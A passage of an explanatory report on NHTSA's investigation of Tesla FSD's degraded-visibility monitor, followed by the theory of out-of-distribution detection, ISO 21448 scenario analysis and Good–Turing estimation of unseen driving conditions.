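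At first the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and all of FSD's response to poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the alleged defect as a failure "to fully detect or respond appropriately" to such conditions.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also narrowed the alleged defect, and the investigation now focuses mainly on the degradation detection system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as that system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

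By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and can include technical tests and comparisons with other manufacturers, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. This analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, so the upgrade is not a ruling that the cars are defective.

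### Missing and late alerts

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until "immediately before the crash occurred". This finding appears in both the opening document and the closing summary of the first phase. Neither gives the number of crashes without any alert, or how many seconds "immediately" means. Engineers need to distinguish missed detections from late ones because a monitor that never reacts to dust may need different training data, while one that reacts too late may only need a lower threshold.

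Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures resemble those in the fog experiments, where missed objects produced no confidence score that could serve as a warning. NHTSA has not said publicly whether Tesla's monitor uses such scores.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented them, since a driver can still fail to react in time after an earlier alert. The figure is also a poor estimate of how often the updated monitor works, because the sample includes only crashes and leaves out every drive on which the old or new version gave a timely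 warning. NHTSA said its concern covered both versions, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The agency did not describe the limits in detail, but any company that searches its records for low-visibility crashes by looking for the monitor's alerts will miss the crashes in which the monitor failed. The agency's definition of a relevant crash originally mentioned conditions that the car detected or a customer alleged, and the 2026 version added conditions identified in an assessment after the crash.

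No one can calculate a crash rate from the nine cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how many miles FSD had driven in fog.

### Whether the monitor detects novelty

The public record does not establish that Tesla's monitor is an OOD detector, or that fog, glare and dust were missing from its training data. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks about the training, validation and test data and the classification thresholds for two pieces of software called the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". These questions suggest a classifier that learned to recognise bad visibility from labelled examples, rather than an OOD detector such as a density model fitted only to clear images, which would have no training examples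 of fog.

Tesla's cars have almost certainly recorded plenty of glare and fog, because both are common and there are millions of cars. But the monitor may not have been trained on those images, since someone first has to select and label them. A late alert could have several causes, and each would leave different traces in Tesla's data.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
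| Too few training examples | Few images of the condition, and many misses in it |
| Features that do not preserve the condition | Many training images, but normal scores in the crash |
| Threshold set too high | A score that rose before the crash but stayed below the threshold |
| Delay after detection | A score that crossed the threshold well before the alert |

Only the first would clearly involve an unfamiliar input, because the others could happen in conditions that were common in the training data.

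### The evidence a regulator can ask for

For each version of the failsafe, NHTSA asks how many images in the training, validation and test sets show fog, glare or airborne dust, and when Tesla expanded the sets. It also requests ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Random selection prevents a company from choosing only the most obvious images. Ten examples might still not reveal a gap in the data, for instance if nearly all the fog images show thin fog.

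The agency also requests counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A single accuracy figure would be almost useless because bad visibility is rare. Suppose a test set has 9,900 clear clips and 100 obscured ones. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 99% of clips. One that detects 60 of the obscured clips but wrongly flags 99 clear ones is right on only 98.6%, although it is far more useful.

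Totals can also hide a failure in one condition. If 80 of the obscured clips show glare and 20 show dust, the second monitor could catch 58 of the glare clips and only two of the dust clips. NHTSA asks for the number of images by condition but does not explicitly ask Tesla to break down hits and misses the same way.

Tesla also has to give the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with any measures it has of severity, such as visibility range. Comparing those distances with speed could show whether the car could stop in time. If FSD could classify a stationary car only within 60 m in some fog, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier could stop in time from about 73 km/h but not from 100 km/h. An alert at 100 km/h would then be justified even if the monitor rated the image as ordinary.

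This fits NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility, which covers conditions that the car cannot clear, as wipers clear rain, and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The definition does not require the condition to be new to the system, so a monitor that detected every unfamiliar image could still fail by this standard if FSD performed badly in familiar glare.

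The agency also asks Tesla to describe any reduced visibility conditions that the system "cannot recognize". Tesla's answer could reveal known gaps, such as smoke that the monitor fails to detect in tests, but it could not include conditions that no one at Tesla has thought of.

### False alarms when bad visibility is rare

A lower threshold would catch more fog and glare, but it would also produce more false alarms. If b is the share of driving time with bad visibility, r the share of that time in which the monitor gives a warning, and f the share of clear time in which it wrongly gives one, then

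false hours per true hour = f(1 − b) / (r b).

Suppose visibility is bad for one hour in 1,000, and the monitor detects all of it but also gives false warnings 5% of the time when visibility is good. It would give about 50 hours of false warnings for each hour of correct ones. Someone who drives an hour a day would get 18 hours of false warnings a year and 22 minutes of correct ones, and would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

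The same monitor would be much more useful in a foggy valley. If there were fog for one hour in 20, the monitor would wrongly flag about one hour for each hour it flagged correctly. A company that sells one version of its software everywhere has to choose a threshold that works in both places or adjust it to local conditions.

In the first example, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the hours of false alarms roughly equal to the hours of true alarms if the monitor still caught everything, but most monitors would not. The better of the two example detectors in the opening section catches only 46% of foggy images at that rate, so it would still give about two hours of false alarms for each hour of true alarms.

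Averaging four independent readings over time halves the random variation, and the same detector then catches more than 99% of the fog at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But consecutive frames are too similar to count as independent. If the readings had to be two seconds apart, the fourth would come six seconds after the first, and a car at 100 km/h travels 167 m in that time.

False alarms do more harm when the car acts on them. In its letter, NHTSA asked about every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking or slowing they caused, and whether missed detections rose as a result. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate 2022 evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).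 That case did not specifically concern the visibility monitor, but it shows why a manufacturer might hesitate to let a sensitive alarm control the brakes.

A company can also make false alarms less annoying by making the alert less noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, may not notice a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons for the change and any studies of how it affected drivers' ability to respond. Until Tesla's answer is public, it is unclear whether false alarms contributed to the change.

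### The time between obscuration and a driver's response

NHTSA divides the warning into stages and asks how long each takes. The first runs from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it. Others run from recognition until the driver is alerted, and from the alert until the system disengages. The agency also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers as it hands over control.

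A car keeps moving during each stage. Suppose it enters dust at 100 km/h, 200 m from a stationary vehicle. If the monitor takes two seconds to detect the dust and the software waits another second before alerting the driver, the car has covered 83 m and has 117 m left. A driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 97 m to react and brake, so the car stops 20 m short of the vehicle.

A driver who takes three seconds to look up, understand the alert and brake will hit the vehicle at about 63 km/h. Reducing the monitor's delay from three seconds to one would give this driver another 56 m, enough to stop. The car could also start slowing as soon as the score rises and warn the driver only once the evidence is stronger.

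For each crash, Tesla has to report the speed at impact, the type of visibility alert, and the time between the last alert and the impact. NHTSA also requests video and vehicle logs. With these, investigators could compare when the view deteriorated with when the monitor reacted, a comparison that the public summaries do not allow.

### Tesla's case for its cameras and its drivers

Tesla has not published a detailed reply to the allegation, so its position has to be inferred from regulatory letters and public statements. Transport Topics reported that the company did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the agency upgraded the case in March 2026.

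The driver remains responsible, and Tesla told NHTSA in April 2024 that its owner's manual, in-car display and instructional video all include warnings that the car is not autonomous and that drivers must stay vigilant. This point is reasonable for fog, because an attentive driver can see fog through the windscreen without a software alert.

However, the driver cannot see how well the cameras are working. Low sun may wash out a camera's image while a visor shades the driver's eyes. Electrek also describes condensation inside the camera housing, which a driver would notice only by checking the camera feed. Even in obvious fog, a driver who has spotted the car ahead may assume that FSD has detected it too, and discover the mistake only when their own car fails to brake.

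In its 2024 request, NHTSA also wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, meaning they had to decide whether conditions suited FSD. In an email attached to the request, NHTSA complained that Tesla had reposted videos of inattentive drivers, which the agency thought conflicted with the company's instructions.

Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of the system in poor visibility. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post whose video described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked whether these and 13 other public statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A successful drive in a whiteout shows that FSD can sometimes handle those conditions, but not how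 often it fails or whether it would warn the driver before failing.

In another of the 15 statements, Tesla wrote that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare", because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day, and something that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about twice a day. But the software learns from an event only if Tesla finds the recording and uses it in training, which is difficult if neither the monitor nor the driver reported anything unusual. The crashes under investigation also involved common conditions, so rarity does not explain them well.

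Tesla's answer to glare is a capability it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings before normal image processing. That could help where processing turns a bright area uniformly white even though the sensor recorded differences within it, but it could not recover detail in pixels where the sensor itself had reached its limit.

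The claim concerns glare, and raw readings would probably help less in fog. In the worked example from the opening section, the dark car and the pale wall differ by about 0.009 in brightness at 190 m. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons at full brightness, random variation in the light is also about 0.009 there. One step in an ordinary 256-level image is 0.004, so the noise is a bigger problem than the coarseness of the steps. Real image processing is more complicated, and only tests in measured fog could show how much raw readings help. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's tests in reduced visibility and for an assessment of whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash.

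Musk has also defended the removal of radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. He argued that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. Electrek disputes this and points out that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

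NHTSA is seeking all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The document is not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence of what the document's tests found.

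### Status in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes, driver alerts and false positives. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the failsafe's training data, its detection range and the conditions it cannot recognise.

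As of early December 2026, no answer from Tesla appears to have become public, nor has any recall or closure of the case. Much of the evidence may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold its marked answers about FSD in reduced visibility, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. It made similar requests for a presentation on photon counting, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and for data on eight incidents, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). One reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

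Tesla may have changed the software in the meantime. The Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026) reports in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* that FSD version 15 adjusted the car's speed control for bad weather in November 2026, but the article is AI-generated and no stronger source confirms the change. Slower driving in fog would give drivers more time to respond to a late alert, even if the monitor took just as long to detect the fog.

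## What can be proved about detecting the unseen

No company could fully answer NHTSA's question about which conditions its system cannot recognise. A detector trained only on familiar data cannot be guaranteed to detect everything unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues proved several theorems to this effect in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their results depend on what a designer assumes about the unfamiliar inputs, and some assumptions make a guarantee possible.

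### One algorithm for every kind of novelty

In the paper's setup, a training algorithm receives n examples from an ID distribution and produces a rule that accepts or flags new inputs. A share π of the new inputs comes from an OOD distribution that the algorithm has never sampled. In the simplest version, with only one known class, the rule's risk is its overall error rate,

R(π) = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out,

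where R_in is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags and R_out is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts.

A domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a value of π. OOD detection is learnable in a set of domains if a single algorithm, given enough examples, gets its average risk as close as desired to the lowest risk that any available rule could reach. The same number of examples must be enough for every domain. If the set includes fog and smog, an algorithm that flags fog perfectly but keeps missing smog does not meet the definition.

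The paper is about new kinds of object, whereas fog on a familiar street is a covariate shift. But when there is only one known class, its argument uses only the distributions of the inputs, so it also applies to fog that a designer wants the car to flag.

### When light fog looks like a hazy training day

One theorem shows that overlap between the ID and OOD distributions can make OOD detection unlearnable. Let H be the set of rules the algorithm can choose from, and let D be a set of domains in which π can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose that in some domain the two distributions overlap, meaning both have positive density on a set of inputs of non-zero measure. Suppose also that some rules in H bring R_in as close to zero as desired, and that others do the same for R_out. Then OOD detection is not learnable in D for H.

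If a lightly fogged street can look exactly like a hazy street in the training set, no algorithm trained only on that set can approach the lowest possible error rate for every frequency with which fog might occur.

| View | Share of familiar images | Share of foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0% |
| Light haze or light fog | 10% | 50% |
| Thick fog | 0% | 50% |

A good rule accepts the clear views and flags the thick fog, so only the middle row is in doubt. Accepting it gives a risk of 0.5π, and flagging it gives 0.1(1 − π). If 1% of new images are foggy, accepting is better, with a risk of 0.5% compared with 9.9%. If half are foggy, flagging is better, with a risk of 5% compared with 25%. The training images are identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which choice to make, and collecting more of them would not help.

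Engineers can partly estimate how often new conditions occur, for example with Good–Turing estimation. But detecting fog also requires an estimate of how much of it looks like haze, and the algorithm has no foggy images to estimate this from.

Detectors can still be useful in light fog despite the theorem. The rule that flags the middle row catches all the fog but raises false alarms on 10% of familiar images. The theorem also does not take into account the size of the overlap. Two normal distributions with means ten standard deviations apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them is wrong only about three times in ten million. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, fix π in advance, and under their definition overlap does not always prevent learning.

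The difficulty remains if AUROC is used instead. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for it. Suppose half the familiar images show haze and half show an orange sunset, while light fog looks just like the haze and brown smog just like the sunset. A detector that ranks haze as strangest has an AUROC of 0.75 for fog but 0.25 for smog, and ranking the sunset as strangest reverses the two figures. For an equal mixture of fog and smog, no ranking can exceed 0.5, because the mixture looks exactly like the familiar images.

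### The gaps between training images

Learning can be impossible even without overlap. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and each available rule accepts every number except one. The algorithm has to find the forbidden number from examples of permitted ones, but any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many candidates. Garov and Chaudhuri use this set of rules to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that, when a perfect rule exists, rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning are also simple enough for OOD detection.

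They then examine which further assumptions make learning possible.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the designer fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | – |
| A known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
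| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not in general, in two or more dimensions | – |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in general |

Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs. It requires the average of two familiar street images to be familiar too, but that average looks like a double exposure.

A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more plausible, and it allows a simple rule that accepts anything within that distance of a training example. Fog has no such gap naturally, because the thinnest fog is almost identical to clear air. A designer could create one by treating visibility above 600 m as familiar, requiring the system to flag fog only when visibility is below 150 m, and allowing either response in between.

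The distance must also be large in the features the detector uses. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible risk when a minimum distance exists and the inputs are suitably bounded. The nearest-neighbour detector did poorly on fog in the street-scene benchmark, which suggests that DeepLabv3+'s features did not provide that separation.

Fang and colleagues also prove that, for fully connected neural networks and non-overlapping distributions, out-of-distribution detection can be learned if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels. A guarantee that holds once the algorithm has seen enough of them may therefore have no practical use.

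### The same fog in different coordinates

The density models described earlier avoid choosing a rule from a fixed set. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that flagging inputs with low density can fail even if the estimated density is exactly right, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose a fleet has recorded visibility V between 0.1 and 10 km, and every doubling of V contains the same share of the images, about 15%. The density of V is then

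p(V) = 1/(V ln 100).

An engineer could equally record the fog coefficient β = 3/V, which contains the same information. When an invertible function changes the coordinate, the density is divided by the amount of local stretching, so

p(β) = p(V) / |dβ/dV| = p(V) · V²/3.

| Coordinate | Density at 100 m visibility | Density at 10 km visibility |
|---|---|---|
| V, in km | 2.17 | 0.022 |
| β, per km | 0.0072 | 0.72 |
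| ln V | 0.217 | 0.217 |

A monitor that flags the 5% of images with the lowest density would flag those with visibility above 7.9 km if it used V, and those with visibility below 126 m if it used β. With ln V, every image has the same density, so density can't determine which images to flag. The choice of variable changes the density but not the probability that visibility lies between 100 and 200 m, which is 15% in all three cases.

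Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, changing a single coordinate can make the densities rank the inputs in the same order as any positive, continuous function. Another change can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. Cameras make changes of this kind when they apply a brightness curve to the sensor's readings.

A ratio of two densities, such as q(x)/p(x), avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. But computing it requires guessing q, the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Flagging low density amounts to guessing that these inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. In the example, an even spread over V puts most of them on clear days, which is why that monitor flags clear days.

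### A blind spot in every test

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a related limit in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* for tests that reduce each input to a single score. Unless the score almost completely identifies the input, some other distribution produces the same scores as the familiar one, and the test can do no better than random guessing at telling the two apart.

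Suppose 100 street views are equally common in training and a faulty camera keeps repeating ten of them. A density test on single frames cannot detect the fault, because each frame has the usual density, but a test that compares successive frames could. Every test has a blind spot, according to the theorem, but the blind spots differ between tests, and some contain only inputs a car would never meet.

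Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about density itself. They attribute failures such as a CIFAR-10 model giving high likelihoods to images of house numbers to errors in the model, and show how small these errors can be. Suppose the familiar distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and the model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 images that should have none. Each familiar image has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each impossible one has 1 in a million, so the model ranks every impossible image above every familiar one. The average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only 0.01, which developers could easily overlook.

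This could be relevant to fog, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones. If a model wrongly assigned even a small amount of probability to smooth images, each one could receive a high likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues also reply to the argument about coordinates. An input that the familiar distribution can never produce has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would always flag it. Le Lan and Dinh counter that even slight Gaussian noise gives every input a positive density. For thick fog, Zhang and colleagues' view seems more useful, since noise would almost never turn a clear street into a white image. Light fog that resembles hazy training images does overlap with the familiar distribution, and a better model cannot remove that overlap.

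When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below zero fits the familiar data badly, but it scores larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar mean were −2 instead, the same model would reach only 0.08. It does better in the first case only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be shifted away from its centre.

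### Inputs that share the same features

If a perception model maps two images to exactly the same features, any score computed from those features must be the same for both. No change to the scoring formula can fix this problem, which is called feature blindness.

Suppose a model measures the contrast across each of two edges at the same distance and keeps only the ratio of the two contrasts. In clear air the contrasts are 0.40 and 0.20. Fog with a transmission of 0.37 reduces them to 0.148 and 0.074, but the ratio is still 2. The ratio may help the model recognise a car in any weather, but it contains no information about the fog.

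*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a general version of this for models trained on a single domain, such as only X-rays or, by extension, only clear streets. If training keeps only the information needed to predict the labels, the features lose all information about the domain. The paper calls this loss inevitable, but the proof assumes an idealised form of compression. Real networks can retain more, and U3HS's features did contain usable information about fog.

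A detector that relies on logits can also miss unfamiliar inputs because, as *CORE* (2026) points out, logits depend only on the part of the features that the final layer uses. If that layer uses only the first of two features, the feature lists (3, 0) and (3, 5) produce the same logits and therefore the same energy score, whereas GradNorm's total feature size rises from 3 to 8.

The information can also be present but too faint for common methods to detect. A theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that distance scores fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs vary mostly along the same few directions and differ only slightly in the others. The paper does not rule out other scoring rules. *DUO* (2026) gives a toy model in which the output error of even the best possible denoising network can rank unfamiliar inputs wrongly, although the network's internal features still separate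 them from familiar ones. The best possible performance on the training task therefore does not ensure that the output is a good warning signal.

### The dispute over classifiers as detectors

Li and colleagues argue that classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting novelty. To support this, they estimated the best result any detector could get from a network's features. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. This "oracle" could not fully separate the harder sets, and its error was over 5% even with the largest DINOv2 network.

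Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method using those features is too strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Their other finding is more convincing. Using unfamiliar images to choose the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

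Adding an "unfamiliar" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy, a monitor trained with fog as its unfamiliar class might catch smog but miss a condition that looks more like a clear day.

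Most of these tests involve new objects. For weather, Li and colleagues' main objection is the conflict described earlier between recognising objects in fog and detecting the fog itself. Training one model for both tasks can make it worse at recognition. In their test, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with covariate shifts by over ten percentage points.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary, but also shows that a poor benchmark result need not reflect a fundamental limit. In one benchmark, the supposedly unfamiliar set included a class the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) supports Li and colleagues' point that the two tasks differ. Across 56 versions of a ResNet-50 and 21 detection methods, average detection first improved and then got worse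 as accuracy on familiar images rose.

### Information that makes a guarantee possible

The impossibility theorems allow unfamiliar inputs to be almost anything, but a designer who cares only about reduced visibility can use a much smaller family of changes. Suppose a map records that a road sign has a contrast of 0.40 in clear air, and a car 50 m away measures the sign's contrast as 0.15. The fog equation then gives a visibility of about 150 m. This test needs no foggy training images and could also respond to smog, smoke or dust, because they reduce contrast too. It would not detect a horse on the road, and a dirty sign could cause a false alarm.

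An extra sensor can remove an overlap that no camera-based rule could resolve. For example, if light fog looks the same as the dry haze in the training images, a humidity sensor could tell them apart. Adding a sensor cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because a rule need not use its readings. But the algorithm still has to learn which readings are normal, and smog in dry air could still be mistaken for haze.

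Unlabelled data from the road are less help than they seem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that adjust their thresholds to recent inputs. Suppose the old threshold flagged 5% of familiar images, and 14.5% of recent images now exceed it. Perhaps 10% of the recent images are foggy, or perhaps a new camera has raised the scores of ordinary images. If the scores look the same either way, a detector that must limit false alarms to 5% in the second case can flag only 5 of every 14.5 high-scoring images. In the first case, it therefore catches at most 34% of the fog. For a false-alarm rate f and a foggy share π, the limit is

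f / (π + f(1 − π)).

A few labelled images or an independent visibility reading could show which explanation is right.

Recognising an unfamiliar condition also does not show how well the car's software will work in it. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a version of this for dynamical systems, whose state changes over time. Two systems, one acceptable and one not, can behave identically in every tested condition and differently elsewhere. Without an assumption that links the tested and untested conditions, a test that wrongly rejects the acceptable system 5% of the time can detect the unacceptable one at most 5% of the time. Likewise, two perception models could agree on every clear image while only one finds pedestrians in smog. Engineers would need labelled smog images, or a justified assumption about how smog changes images, to know which model they had.

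## ISO 21448 and the estimation of unseen conditions

No detector is guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar condition. Engineers can still search for such conditions before a car meets them, and estimate how often it will meet one they missed. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) sets out a way to organise that search for road vehicles.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough. It applies if the camera works but the software misses a pedestrian in fog, whereas a broken camera falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448's term for such a weakness is "functional insufficiency." The weakness can lie in performance, such as a sensor's limited range, or in the specification, if nobody wrote down what the car should do in smog.

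### Four areas of scenarios

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The software's poor classification is the insufficiency, and whatever circumstance led to the mistake is the triggering condition. A condition is only a potential triggering condition until someone establishes that it can have this effect. Thin fog is not a triggering condition if the software still detects everyone in it.

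The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from bad visibility.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: listed fog in which the car misses people | Area 1: listed fog that the car handles |
| Unknown | Area 3: unlisted smog in which the car misses people | Area 4: unlisted smog that the car handles |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing the risk in areas 2 and 3. Engineers can work on area 2 directly, but they have to find the scenarios in area 3 first. They start from a list of scenario factors and can reason backwards from a failure to its possible causes. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), when engineers understand too little about how the car interacts with its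 surroundings, the standard recommends a more exploratory analysis of those interactions.

Analysis can find only scenarios that someone thinks of, so the standard also requires evidence about unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the recommended methods, which are exploration on real roads and long-term fleet testing. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars in the field.

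Simulation is cheaper, but it can find only some unseen conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts for a simulator and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. This can reveal unexpected combinations of obstacles and narrow passages, but it cannot reveal smog unless somebody has already programmed it into the simulator.

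### How smog gets onto the list

If a team lists rain, snow and fog but not smog, then smog is in area 3 or area 4, and nobody knows which. The team might discover the omission when an analyst goes through everything that can float in the air, or when an engineer reviews the recording of a test car that braked late on a smoggy morning.

Smog is now a potential triggering condition. The team tests the car in it and finds that the software misses pedestrians at 200 m visibility, which puts that scenario in area 2. To make the car safer, the team can retrain the software, add a sensor, limit the speed, hand control to a person or exclude smog from the ODD. Even exclusion, which looks like the cheapest choice, requires the car to recognise smog so that it can detect when it has left its ODD.

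Patel and colleagues describe a remedy for fog, proposed by Cao and others, in which the car estimates visibility and adapts the filter it uses to estimate its position. This remedy could also work in smog if the car could still estimate visibility there.

A single entry for "smog" would be too coarse. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models with added sensor noise and found that one noise limit for all six scenarios was needlessly strict in four. It proposes a limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures. A smog entry could likewise have different visibility limits for motorways and car parks.

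Once the car passes its smog tests, the scenario moves to area 1, but only for the conditions tested. A car that passes in brown smog at noon may still fail in it at dusk. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the errors those tests can find.

### Unknown to the engineer, the car or the model

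In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do argue that engineers usually interpret "unknown" from their own point of view, although the car and its models have different gaps in knowledge. They also distinguish things outside an agent's knowledge (unknown unknowns) from things it has the knowledge to recognise but overlooks (unknown knowns). The table gives their examples.

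| Point of view | Unknown unknown | Unknown known |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pedestrians in a kind of clothing missing from the training data | A pedestrian it recognises in one frame and misses in the next |
| Car | Snow in a region where nobody trained the car for snow | A pedestrian that the lidar finds but the software ignores because it gives priority to the camera |
| Engineers | A pedestrian in a reflective costume | Poor results for people of one race, when the engineers assumed the model would work for everyone |

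Smog can have a different status in each row. If engineers list it but collect no images of it, it is a known condition to them but is missing from the model's training data. If nobody lists it, a model trained on fog may still work in smog, because models generalise to some inputs that were not in their training data.

An OOD detector can alert the car to a condition before the engineers know about it. When it flags smog that nobody has listed, smog becomes a known unknown for the car, which can slow down. A flag that only sounds a chime protects just that trip. The engineers learn about the smog only if the car saves the images and someone examines them, which can move smog out of area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) for the whole fleet.

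### Estimating the chance of a new condition

Good–Turing estimation, mentioned earlier, uses a log of what has already happened to estimate the chance of something new. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. The formula is

P(new) ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

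Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj explain in *Just Wing It* (2024) why this estimate works. An observation would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the log if its type appears nowhere else in the log. This is true exactly for the types that occurred once, so f₁/n is the share of observations that would have been surprises.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 hours of driving, with one type of condition per hour, and 12 types occurred only once. The chance that the next hour brings a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.0012. At that rate, a car encounters a new type about once every 830 hours.

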